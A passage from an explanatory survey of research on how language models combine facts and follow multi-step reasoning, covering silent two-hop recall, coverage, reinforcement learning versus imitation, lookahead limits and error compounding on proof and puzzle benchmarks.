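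The speed of learning depended on how many two-hop conclusions the training data contained for each single fact, not on the total number of entities and facts. With 18 conclusions per fact instead of about 7, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new pairs before it had finished fitting its training data.

To find out why some pairs failed, Wang and colleagues examined the internal states of the network, which processes its input in eight successive layers. They checked which word each state most resembled, and replaced individual states with those from a different question to see whether the answer changed. They found that the lower layers looked up the first fact and stored the result, such as "Michelle". The upper layers then used that result to look up the second fact.

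This works only if the upper layers have their own copy of the second fact. Training creates such a copy only for facts that serve as the second step in some training example. When facts had appeared in training only on their own, the network still identified the right intermediate entity, but its upper layers had no copy of the second fact.

This explanation also accounts for the delay. The network would have to store over 310,000 items to memorise every fact and conclusion. Looking facts up in two stages requires at most two copies of each fact, or about 80,000 items. Training mildly penalises large parameters, which in the long run favours the method that stores fewer items.

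The network did better when it had to compare two entities, such as working out which of two people is younger. After long training, it succeeded even with facts it had seen only on their own. The two lookups don't depend on each other, so the network could do both in the lower layers and needed only one copy of each fact. Wang and colleagues also found that a network whose layers share parameters did better at joining facts it had seen only on their own.

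A causal chain is more like the question about Barack's wife, because the effect in one link is the cause in the next. A model might have learned that dust on a mirror hides comets and still fail to use this fact silently as the second step of an explanation. If the model first writes "dust builds up on the mirror", it can then recall the effect of dust as a new first step. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence about silent reasoning than about reasoning with written steps. How well large pretrained models recall and combine two facts is a separate question.

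Ye and colleagues (2025) studied similar problems in *How Do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* They found that teaching the single facts separately mainly speeds up learning and does not determine whether it happens, according to a summary in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026). This fits with Wang and colleagues' finding that a network also needs training examples that use facts together.

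### The coverage principle

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, tried to predict exactly which new combinations a network can handle by matching patterns alone. Their account is known as the coverage principle, and it rests on two definitions:

- **Functional equivalence:** two fragments of input are equivalent if they have appeared in at least k shared contexts and always led to the same result as each other in those contexts.
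- **Coverage:** the coverage of a set of training data is every input that one can reach from a training example by swapping equivalent fragments, one after another.

Suppose a learner watches someone mix two chemicals and then add a third. It knows nothing about chemistry and sees only these results:

- A and B, then P: green
- C and D, then P: green
- A and B, then Q: blue

The first two results suggest that "A and B" and "C and D" are interchangeable. If one shared context is enough evidence (k = 1), the learner can swap them in the third result and predict that C and D followed by Q gives blue, a combination that is new but covered. If the learner has seen E and F only with R, and has never seen R with the other pairs, it has no basis for predicting what E and F followed by Q will give, even if E and F produce the same intermediate substance as A and B.

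Chang and colleagues tested this with small transformers trained from scratch on random tables with 50 symbols. Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about one in 50, however long the models trained. Inside it, the models learned combinations sooner when there were more shared contexts, and one was often not enough. Making the models about 20 times larger didn't change how steeply the amount of data needed grew with the number of symbols.

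This may help explain the frequency effects that Kandpal and colleagues found. A rare combination can be covered in principle but have so few shared contexts that the model behaves as if it were not covered.

The method also worked poorly when one variable affected the outcome by two routes, as when exercise affects heart disease partly through cholesterol and partly in other ways. Two people with the same cholesterol can then differ in risk because they exercise different amounts. Chang and colleagues found that their networks formed different internal representations of the intermediate state in different contexts, rather than a single one. Training on written-out steps reduced the data needed, but fully solved the problem only when the training data included nearly every combination.

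These limits apply only to pattern matching. Chang and colleagues used random tables so that the network had no general rule to discover, but real causal chains have more regularities to learn. For instance, disabling a guard tends to let through whatever it was blocking, whether the guard is a valve or a password. Chang and colleagues also describe two other ways to generalise: using general properties of an operation, and recognising that the same operation occurs in more than one place. A model could therefore be able to work out a new causal chain that is outside the coverage of its training data.

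Their definition concerns new inputs to a single fixed task. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) studies a related condition, module coverage, for new combinations of tasks. Again, having seen the parts in other combinations may not be enough. In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026), researchers trained a language model to apply operation B then A to a text, and C then B, and tested it on C then A. The model had learned something about the rules but had not fully separated the operations.

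### Is chain of thought a "mirage"?

Writing out the intermediate steps should avoid the problem Wang and colleagues found, but may create others. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to transform strings of letters and write out each step. The models did well on problems like those in their training data, but their accuracy fell sharply when the combination of transformations, the length or the format was new. The paper calls chain of thought a "mirage" that disappears outside the training distribution.

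Here too, results from small models may not hold for large pretrained ones. The small models may have failed only because their training was so narrow, whereas a large model is trained on worked solutions in thousands of subjects.

That objection is reasonable, but pretraining alone does not solve the problem. In similar experiments, a pretrained 8-billion-parameter model still mostly failed on new combinations after one kind of training, but often succeeded after another.

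### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran these experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters and gave them uninformative names such as func_16. One function deletes repeated letters and another puts marks around each letter. Applying the first and then the second to "aab" gives "ab" and then "«a»«b»".

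Yuan and colleagues first taught the model each function separately. They showed it the function's code while it generated worked solutions, kept the correct ones, and trained it on those with the code removed. They then divided the functions into two groups, had the model practise combining functions from one group, and tested it on combinations from the other.

They compared two ways of training a model on the same problems. In rejection fine-tuning, the model generates solutions and is then trained to imitate the correct ones. In reinforcement learning, it keeps generating new solutions and receives a reward when the final string is right.

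After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, the model solved 64% of new pairs, just under 30% of triples and 15% of problems with four functions. After rejection fine-tuning, it solved only 15% of pairs and never more than 2.6% of triples. After reinforcement learning on single functions, it solved less than 25% of pairs and almost no triples.

After rejection fine-tuning, more than half of the model's answers to triples ignored the combination, for example by working out only one function. Reinforcement learning on pairs eliminated this mistake, and the most common remaining error was applying a single function incorrectly.

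Even so, the scores are lower than errors on single functions would suggest. If the model applied each function correctly 90% of the time and errors were independent, it would solve about 73% of triples. Functions may be harder to apply in combination because earlier ones can produce longer or stranger strings than the model was trained on.

The ability to combine steps also carried over to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on combinations of string functions raised a model's score on three-number games from about 17% to 35% when the model had also learned the basics of Countdown. A model given the same reinforcement learning without those basics failed completely.

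In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (June 2026), Kong, Liu and colleagues extended these experiments. They used 24 of the functions and added ten patterns for passing results between them, so that a later function could receive the output of one earlier step or several. In one experiment, they trained a model only on combinations of three functions (depth 3) and tested it at depths 1 to 8. With supervised fine-tuning alone, in which the model imitates worked solutions, accuracy on new combinations dropped quickly as depth increased. Adding reinforcement learning raised accuracy by about 40 percentage points on average.

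The table compares results after imitation with results after reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer. Fu and Liu's figures are for their Llama model. CFQ is a test in which models translate questions into database queries.

| Study | New combinations in the test | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Two string functions | 15% | 64% |
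| Yuan and colleagues | Three string functions, after practice on two | At most 2.6% | 27% |
| Kong and colleagues | Two string functions | 30% | 67% |
| Kong and colleagues | Three string functions | 22% | 55% |
| Kong and colleagues | Four string functions, after practice on three | 4.8% | 42.6% |
| Fu and Liu | SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% |
| Fu and Liu | SCAN, longer commands | 11.9% | 18.5% |
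| Fu and Liu | CFQ | 81.1% | 83.1% |

Yuan and colleagues' comparison is the fairest, because both versions of the model started from the same point and trained on the same problems. Kong and colleagues added reinforcement learning after supervised training, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. But their supervised version had learned its training problems well and had trouble mainly with new ones. On combinations it had already seen, it scored 91% for two functions and 83% for three.

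Fu and Liu reported much smaller gains in May 2026. One possible reason is that their models had little opportunity to work through intermediate steps. Another is that the imitating models already did fairly well on some of the tests, which left less room for improvement.

### Does the model learn a new skill or use an old one more often?

Yuan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning taught their model something new. They let the original and trained models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. On combinations of five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. If reinforcement learning had only made existing good answers more likely, the lead should have shrunk with more attempts.

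In Fu and Liu's experiments, the original model caught up with the model trained by reinforcement learning when each had ten attempts. On long SCAN commands, the original model scored 11.0% with one attempt and 23.8% with ten, while the model trained with a simple right-or-wrong reward scored 18.6% and 23.8%. Reinforcement learning here seems mostly to have made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce.

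Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, also found no new methods. They gave a small model arithmetic problems in which symbols replaced the usual numbers. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number. The model could work forwards or backwards, and each method suited one type of problem.

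In experiments by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, a model that had learned only to work forwards levelled off at about 60% during reinforcement learning, and one that had learned only to work backwards levelled off at about 50%. A model that had learned both reached at least 95%, because it learned when to use each method. Reinforcement learning made a model better at a method it already knew, including at chaining more steps together, only when the practice problems were harder than those in its earlier supervised training.

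Knowing both methods may matter for causal questions, since predicting an effect means working forwards and explaining one means working backwards. A model that has practised only prediction might not learn to trace causes from rewards for correct answers alone.

These findings are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already does at least occasionally. Kong and colleagues express this mathematically. Let p be the probability that a model takes some useful step, and let Δ be the difference in its success rate with and without that step. The step is then more common among successful attempts than among all attempts, by an amount proportional to

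p(1 − p)Δ

Reward can gradually make a step more common even if the model takes it in only 2% of attempts, but if p is zero, the model has nothing to learn from. Yuan and colleagues' model had trained on worked solutions only for single functions. Before reinforcement learning, it could still solve many two-function problems given enough attempts, so it had some successes to learn from.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* provides a stricter test, because the researchers knew everything in the model's pretraining data. They trained a transformer on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. Afterwards, the model solved problems that the original rarely solved even with far more attempts, and it built reliable procedures that combined several rules. Rejection fine-tuning helped at first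 but levelled off, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. When the researchers varied the pretraining data, they found that pretraining had to organise the rules into procedures that reinforcement learning could build on, as well as expose the model to the individual rules.

### What does a model need to practise?

Training a model on skills separately usually isn't enough to teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on individual maths skills above 69%, but in almost all cases models that had mastered two skills still failed when a problem needed both. Kong and colleagues trained the same starting model in two ways. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised its accuracy on new four-function problems from 4.8% to 14.8%, while the same amount of training on three-function problems raised it to 42.6%.

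Training doesn't have to include the combination being tested, but it should include combinations that use each of its parts. When Kong and colleagues removed a third of the functions from reinforcement learning, accuracy fell on problems that used them. Adding these functions back on their own did little for deeper combinations, but adding back combinations that contained them recovered much of the lost accuracy. The model did best when the combinations in reinforcement learning were entirely different from those it had already imitated.

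Models were therefore most likely to combine steps successfully in a new way when they knew every step, had practised using those steps in other combinations, and could already solve a few similar problems by chance. The glove factory story from the previous section may meet these conditions, but a chain made of obscure facts is less likely to.

### Combinations that switch or branch

Difficulty also depends on how the steps are arranged. In a September 2026 paper, He and colleagues distinguished three levels. The easiest is a chain that repeats one skill, such as inserting one number after another into a list. The next is a chain that switches between skills, such as inserting and deleting. The hardest is a task that splits into branches whose results must be combined.

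Causal chains differ in the same way. In the zorbin story, flen switches off the dral, which is a different kind of link from tover cracking the ulm. The two branches also meet at the ulm, whose state depends on both tover and the dral.

He et al. used reinforcement learning to train one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on single operations and another on sequences of operations. Training on sequences also helped with single operations, but training on single operations helped little with sequences. The gap was wider when the sequence switched between skills, and widest for branching tasks. On branching tasks, both copies handled the single operations almost perfectly, but the copy trained only on single operations quickly fell to near zero on the full task as problems grew. Training on full tasks helped a great deal, though accuracy still dropped steeply as problems grew.

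They also derived an upper limit on how often a model should fail at a task with several steps:

probability of failure ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the model's error rate on single steps like those in its training, and C measures how well that training covers the situations that arise during the longer task. If the coverage is perfect, C equals the number of steps, so a 1% error rate per step means at most a 10% chance of failure over ten steps. If the least-practised situation is instead five times as common in the longer task as in training, C rises to 50 and the limit rises to 50%. The model may still fail much less often than that, but its low error rate on single steps no longer guarantees that it will.

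In branching tasks, several next steps may be possible at once, which never happens when a model is trained on one step at a time. The formula then gives no guarantee, even if the model is perfect on individual steps.

He and colleagues also compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on sequences that switched between skills. Supervised fine-tuning worked well on problems as long as those in training but deteriorated sharply on longer ones, while reinforcement learning held up better. The practice on sequences and the reward improved accuracy only modestly when new tasks required a skill the model had not practised, such as working in several dimensions or turning a story about clinic appointments into a formal problem.

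## How long a chain can a model follow?

Kong and colleagues tested combinations of at most eight functions, but the causal chain behind an accident or an illness can be much longer. How far a model can follow a chain depends mainly on whether it writes out the steps. Without written steps, most models can follow only two or three links when they must recall the facts themselves. With written steps, a model can follow hundreds of links under good conditions, but it can make a mistake at each one.

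### Why silent reasoning runs out of room

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. In Wang and colleagues' networks, the two look-ups of a two-hop question happened in different layers. Each further hop needs the result of the one before, so a long enough chain uses up all the layers.

Writing out the steps gets around this, because the model can start again at the first layer after each one.

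In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models from scratch to follow chains of two, three and four hops without writing out the intermediate steps. The number of layers the models needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, while the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially. For instance, if three hops took ten times as much data as two, four hops would take a hundred times as much as two.

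The theory of computation gives a related limit. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and no written steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which very shallow circuits can solve by doing many simple operations in parallel. Tracking five objects through a long series of shuffles is probably outside this class, although nobody has proved it. A transformer can do it if it writes out a number of steps proportional to the number of shuffles. The limit concerns problems of unlimited length, so it doesn't tell us how many shuffles a particular model can track without writing out steps.

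### Recalling two facts at once

Press and colleagues described a "compositionality gap" in language models in 2023. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the gap as failure on two-hop questions by models that can answer both single-hop questions. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) instead define it as the difference between a model's success rate on the whole task and the product of its success rates on the parts. If a model answers each single-hop question 80% of the time and the two-hop question 50% of the time, the product is 64% and the gap by this definition is 14 percentage points. Both definitions focus on failures that missing facts don't explain. Pushkin and Abbé report that the gap did not shrink as models grew in Press and colleagues' results.

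A model can also answer a multi-step question correctly without following the steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. If "Scarlett Johansson" often appeared near "United States" in a model's training data, the model may answer correctly without recalling the year. They therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models could still combine the facts about 80% of the time when the unstated middle fact was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year.

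In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni and colleagues controlled the training more tightly by teaching invented facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. Without writing out the intermediate step, the models could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one, but they could not combine two invented facts. An early version of the paper called this failure the "two-hop curse". Wang and colleagues' results suggest a possible reason for the difference. Real facts appear in many contexts during pretraining, so a model may be more likely to store them where a second look-up can reach them.

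In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how the company's own model Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a two-step question. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated an internal representation of Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced this representation with the one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". They also found a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was combining two steps and using a learned association at the same time.

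The steps may not always happen in this order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) argues that models recall facts across the words of a question as well as from layer to layer. Context that builds up along the question can make a later fact available even if the model hasn't yet recalled the earlier ones. This kind of recall influenced the final answer more in weaker models and on questions with more hops.

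Models learn silent two-hop recall slowly from pretraining alone. *Physics of Language Models* (November 2026) tested this by giving models three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, then asking for a birth year. Guessing would score 33.3%. No model reliably beat guessing, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but most of this advantage disappeared when researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

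### Facts in the prompt and facts in memory

The models in these experiments were small or several years old, but many recent ones have the same weakness. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with their reasoning modes off. Three of the largest (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) were also tested on chains of up to six facts built from Wikidata, a public database. A two-hop question might be "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?"

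When the models had to recall the facts, they answered 37–64% of two-hop questions correctly and at most 12% of those with four or more hops. Missing knowledge can't explain this, because Detkov and colleagues used a chain only if the model had correctly answered every single-hop question in it. When the prompt stated the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains, the models correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions, but only 4–29% of six-hop questions.

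Models did best on long chains when the prompt stated the facts under their real names, scoring 36–71% at six hops. Using a new name therefore does little harm when the chain is short, but removes a source of help when it is long. This matters for stories like the one about zorbin, where a model can rely only on the prompt.

The models did much worse on random networks than on chains. Detkov and colleagues also gave them random networks of 50 to 60 points and asked them to name a point exactly two links from a given start. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron succeeded 9–40% of the time, although they almost never failed to name a direct neighbour. The task involves more than following two links, because a model also has to rule out points that are direct neighbours.

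### Using the same layers more than once

Some newer designs, called looped or recurrent-depth transformers, run the same layers several times before producing a token. Looping lets a network return to facts stored in its early layers, which addresses the obstacle that Wang and colleagues found. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this obstacle depth-local storage.

In *SanSi* (2026), a small looped model solved puzzles about chains of truth-tellers and liars, each puzzle needing an exact number of dependent steps. The model was at least 75% accurate on puzzles of up to 3 steps after one loop, 6 after two, and 11 after four, which was three steps beyond its longest training example. Running it for more than the eight loops used in training did not improve results further.

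Looping may also help explain a sudden improvement in OpenAI's models. In an informal test from September 2026, Subramani gave 24 questions to GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and told them to answer without reasoning. Subramani estimated that Astra could manage roughly four or five hops, even when some facts were fairly rare, and Sol two or three. Four of the questions show the effect of lengthening the chain. They differ only in how they describe a city whose airport is named after an inventor. Each asks which chemical element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in the inventor's surname.

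| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

These are four versions of one question, so a single awkward fact could account for much of the decline. But the improvement over Sol also appears in a larger set of tasks. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models up to GPT-5.5 and attributed most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* later reported that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve about half of tasks that take a person around 15 to 40 minutes. Astra scored much higher than earlier models on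 tasks made of dependent steps, including causal reasoning and multi-hop look-ups.

Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, cites press reports that Astra uses recurrent depth. Its total depth of computation is apparently still within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence, not looping. Subramani found this unconvincing and suggested that repeated access to facts in the early layers matters more than total depth.

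### Lookahead

Counting hops is a poor guide to difficulty when a path branches. Suppose the links are as follows, and a model has to find a path from 5 to 6:

- 5 → 4
- 5 → 3
- 4 → 1
- 3 → 6

One step from 5 leads to 4 or 3, and neither is the goal. A second step leads from 4 to 1 and from 3 to 6. It takes both steps to see that 3 was the right first move, so the problem has a lookahead of two. Lookahead is the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to determine the correct next step. Breadth-first search explores everything one link away, then everything two links away, and so on.

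If 5 led only to 3, the lookahead would be one no matter how far away the goal was, because there would be only one path to follow. A causal chain of a hundred links with no side branches therefore has a lookahead of one. A detective with four suspects may need a larger lookahead for a much shorter chain, if each suspect's story stays consistent for several steps before a contradiction appears.

Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, studied whether training can extend how far a model searches silently. They generated sets of rules with invented words, such as "if Alice is a zorbi, then Alice is a…", and trained models to give the next step of a proof immediately. In curriculum learning, training started with only small lookaheads. Whenever a model reached 98% accuracy, the maximum lookahead and the number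 of invented words each increased by a fixed amount.

With this method, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, reached 98% accuracy on problems with lookaheads of up to 256. When its training covered the full range of difficulty from the start, the same model levelled off at about 45% with the same amount of computation. Guessing would score 50% on the hardest problems, which had two branches. On problems with lookaheads of up to 128, both methods eventually worked, but training on the full range from the start needed 1.25 to 2.27 times as much computation as graded training. Large jumps in difficulty removed the benefit of graded training. When the maximum lookahead rose by 64 at each stage, progress stopped at 128.

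Progress also slowed as training continued. Huang, Nickell and colleagues found that it closely followed the curve

L = Lmax × [1 − exp(−(C ÷ C₀)ᵏ)]

where L is the lookahead reached, C is the amount of computation, and C₀ and k set the shape of the curve. Lmax is the ceiling that the curve approaches but never passes. In Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data, the estimated ceiling was 51 for the model with 410 million parameters, 82 for 1.4 billion and 235 for 2.8 billion. This differs from an earlier finding by Saparov and colleagues that larger transformers were no better at silent search. Size isn't everything, though, since the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B had an estimated ceiling of 324. Without pretraining, its ceiling was only about 120.

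The evidence for a ceiling is stronger for Pythia-1.4B than for Pythia-2.8B. Pythia-1.4B reached a lookahead of 75, close to its estimated limit, and used about 42% of its computation on the last five stages. Pythia-2.8B reached only 133, so its estimated ceiling of 235 is a long extrapolation. The ceilings are also specific to this training method, and a better one might raise them.

A network with only 28 layers, like Qwen3-0.6B, could reach a lookahead of 256 when the prompt lists every link. It could join neighbouring links in pairs, then join the pairs into chains of four, and so on, covering 256 links in eight rounds. It can't do this with facts from memory, because each lookup depends on the result of the previous one. This would explain why silent search through a prompt can go so much further than silent recall, though accuracy scores alone can't confirm it.

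The training also helped with some ordinary reasoning tests. A larger Qwen model did better with graded training than without it on 11 of 14 benchmarks, and eight of these gains were statistically significant. The largest gain was on ProofWriter, a test of multi-step deduction, where accuracy rose from 40.6% to 54.9%. These results come from a single training run for each method.

### How errors add up over written steps

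If a model gets each written step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the probability that all n steps are right is pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, a model gets all of 10 steps right about 90% of the time, but all of 100 steps only about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it gets all 100 right about 90% of the time. Reducing the error rate tenfold therefore allows a chain about ten times as long at the same overall success rate.

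In an influential version of this argument, *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) claims that transformers reduce multi-step reasoning to pattern matching, so errors compound as tasks become more complex. It also describes "propagation errors", in which a model makes an early mistake and then reasons correctly from the wrong result.

*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) found a decline of roughly this shape in five models on tasks of 5 to 50 steps. In one domain, the three strongest models behaved as if they got each step right about 92–93% of the time. At 93%, a model would complete 50 steps less than 3% of the time. In another domain, a Claude model's per-step rate was 98.7%, at which it would complete 50 steps about 52% of the time. In the remaining domain, 1,953 of 2,000 attempts failed, and every model made its first mistake around the third or fourth step on average. The models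 seem to have lacked a working method for these tasks, so chain length mattered less.

The formula no longer applies if a model checks its work. Let e be the probability of an error at each step and c the probability that the model notices and corrects it. The chance of finishing correctly becomes

[1 − e(1 − c)]ⁿ

A model with a 1% error rate per step would complete a 100-step chain correctly about 37% of the time. If it corrected 90% of its mistakes, that would rise to about 90%. Backtracking has the same effect if the model recognises a dead end and returns to the right place. But a check can also introduce errors, for example when it leads the model to abandon a correct step.

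The formula also fails when errors aren't independent. A model with a 1% error rate per step will never finish a hundred-step chain if it always gets the same step wrong, but if all its mistakes fall in 1% of problems, it will finish the other 99%.

### The Deep Reasoning Dataset

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, tested how long a chain models can follow by writing out their reasoning. They began with an existing benchmark of paths through networks, on which two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 99% and 96%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, which are not reasoning models, scored 75% and 79%. But the benchmark's average lookahead was below about 1.8, though its networks had many points.

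They therefore built the Deep Reasoning Dataset, a set of 2,220 problems, in four steps:

1. A program generated networks with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches at the start, with ten for each combination.
2. It also generated chains with no branches, from 2 to 1,536 links long.
3. In one version of the task, it listed the links as pairs of numbers and asked for a complete path from start to goal. A path always existed.
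4. In another version, it turned each link into a sentence with invented words, such as "If someone is imuack then they are detmi", and asked only for the next step of a proof.

On the numbered networks, the reasoning models did well until lookaheads reached around 100 to 200, then failed almost completely. The drop came earlier when there were more branches. Models without reasoning training failed at shorter lookaheads. Rameshkumar and colleagues also tried the full version of o3 on a few problems with lookaheads of 300 and 512. It solved 10% of those with two branches and none of the others.

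The sentences were harder, even though the models had to supply only one step. The accuracy of R1 and o3 began to collapse at lookaheads between 10 and 64. It settled near the level of guessing, which is 50% with two branches and 25% with four.

Accuracy also fell on long chains without branches, where the model only had to find each next link in a shuffled list. When Rameshkumar and colleagues listed the links in the right order, all the models were nearly perfect. The models could therefore follow a long chain, but had trouble finding the next link among hundreds of others. This search is still needed when an investigator has a box of unsorted records, but not when a witness has described an accident in order.

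The researchers read 40 of R1's failed attempts at problems with a lookahead of 300 or more. R1 wrongly concluded that no path existed in half of them and gave an incorrect path in the other half. Some attempts contained more than one kind of mistake.

| Mistake | 20 answers of "no path" | 20 incorrect paths |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a listed link partway through | 15 | 13 |
| Overlooked one of the branches at the start | 5 | 3 |
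| Invented a link | 2 | 16 |

When R1 missed a link and concluded that no path existed, its later steps were usually consistent with one another. These failures are propagation errors of the kind Dziri and colleagues described.

Rameshkumar and colleagues also measured the lookahead between points in real networks, including a large graph of facts from Wikidata and collections of citations, biological interactions and computer code. Most values were small, and a lookahead of 100 was at the 99th percentile in both the Wikidata graph and a combined set of 24 other networks. The reasoning models could therefore handle most of these problems but not the rarest ones. These networks are only a rough guide to causal explanation because most of their links are not causal.

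The comparison with mathematical proofs is weaker. Half of the proofs in the NaturalProofs collection had more than about 16 lines and a quarter had more than about 32, which is where the models began to fail on next steps. But the researchers used the number of lines as a substitute for lookahead, and a long proof may offer few real choices. When they planted a mistake in real proofs and asked models to find it, accuracy fell sharply for longer proofs. The models also reported mistakes in unaltered proofs, partly because the collection contains errors and unclear passages.

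Rameshkumar and colleagues concluded that reasoning models don't generalise beyond the complexity of their training examples. Their results are consistent with that, but the researchers could not examine the training data of any of these models. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025.

### Newer models on deeper proofs

In October 2026, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim gave a similar test to eight newer reasoning models in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*. Prolog is a programming language for logic, in which the rule "p(X,Y) :- q(Y,X), s(X)" means that p(X,Y) holds if q(Y,X) and s(X) both hold. The models had to decide whether a statement followed from a list of rules and facts in random order. Half of the statements did, so guessing would score 50%.

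All eight models were nearly perfect on shallow proofs, but most were close to guessing beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 did well up to depth 12, but its accuracy fell sharply between depths 14 and 16. GPT-5.5 remained accurate up to depth 16 and scored 67% at depth 20. *GraphNIAH* (October 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and several Gemini models on real networks and also found that every model's accuracy fell as questions became deeper.

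Depth 20 in the Prolog test is much harder than a chain of 20 links. Most rules have several conditions, each with rules of its own, so the proof branches. A typical problem had 95 rules at depth 10 and 1,820 at depth 20, and the proof needed all of them. Even a model that applied each rule correctly 99.96% of the time would apply all 1,820 correctly only about 48% of the time. Al-Negheimish and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned a robust method even for simple, linear proofs, but most of the proofs in this test were long and branching.

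They also separated the effect of depth from that of text length. In the main test, four open models averaged 99% at depth 0, where the answer is one of the listed facts, and 70% at depth 10. When the researchers asked questions of different depths about the same long list, accuracy was 86% at depth 0 and 68% at depth 10. A long list therefore makes even a single look-up less reliable, and additional steps lower accuracy further.

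As proofs became deeper, most models answered more often that the statement could not be proved. Some correct rejections therefore don't show that the model found the gap in the proof. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 statements, but its reasoning summary identified the missing fact in only 34 of those cases. In others, it named a fact that was not missing or gave no reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements.

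Most of the models typically wrote fewer than 20,000 of the 64,000 tokens allowed, though Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that a larger limit might still help at greater depths. The test didn't let models run programs, and an ordinary Prolog interpreter solved each problem in about half a second. When a causal chain has explicit rules, a model may do better to write them as a program than to work through them itself.

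### Puzzles, token limits and hard steps

Much of the public argument about long chains of reasoning began with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle and made the puzzles larger until accuracy collapsed. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Giving the models a method for solving this puzzle made little difference.

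Lawsen replied that the models may have run out of tokens. They had to list every move, and a tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. The same models could write a short program that produced the whole solution. But token limits don't explain the Deep Reasoning Dataset results, because R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their limits and tended to write less as the lookahead increased.

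Pushkin and Abbé's March 2026 experiments separate knowing a method from carrying it out. The tasks were the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, in which two groups of n pieces swap places along a line in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt explained the best strategy. The model made each move in a separate call that showed only the current position, to keep old mistakes and long histories from interfering.

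On the Tower of Hanoi, errors were rare and spread fairly evenly, so voting, which means asking the model for each move several times and taking the most common answer, worked well. In Checkers Jumping, most moves were almost always right, but a few went wrong more than half the time, and voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 96% of Checkers Jumping puzzles with n = 16, which take 288 moves, but none with n = 15, which take 255. The longer puzzle evidently did not include a position that the model usually got wrong.

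LEAD, the method Pushkin and Abbé propose, looks ahead when repeated attempts at a move differ. The model works out the next eight moves from the current position and from the one before it, and the program compares what these sequences imply for the disputed move. This helps because a wrong move may lead to an obvious contradiction a few moves later. With LEAD, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 0% to 100% for n = 15, and o4-mini's rose from 0% to 76% for n = 13.

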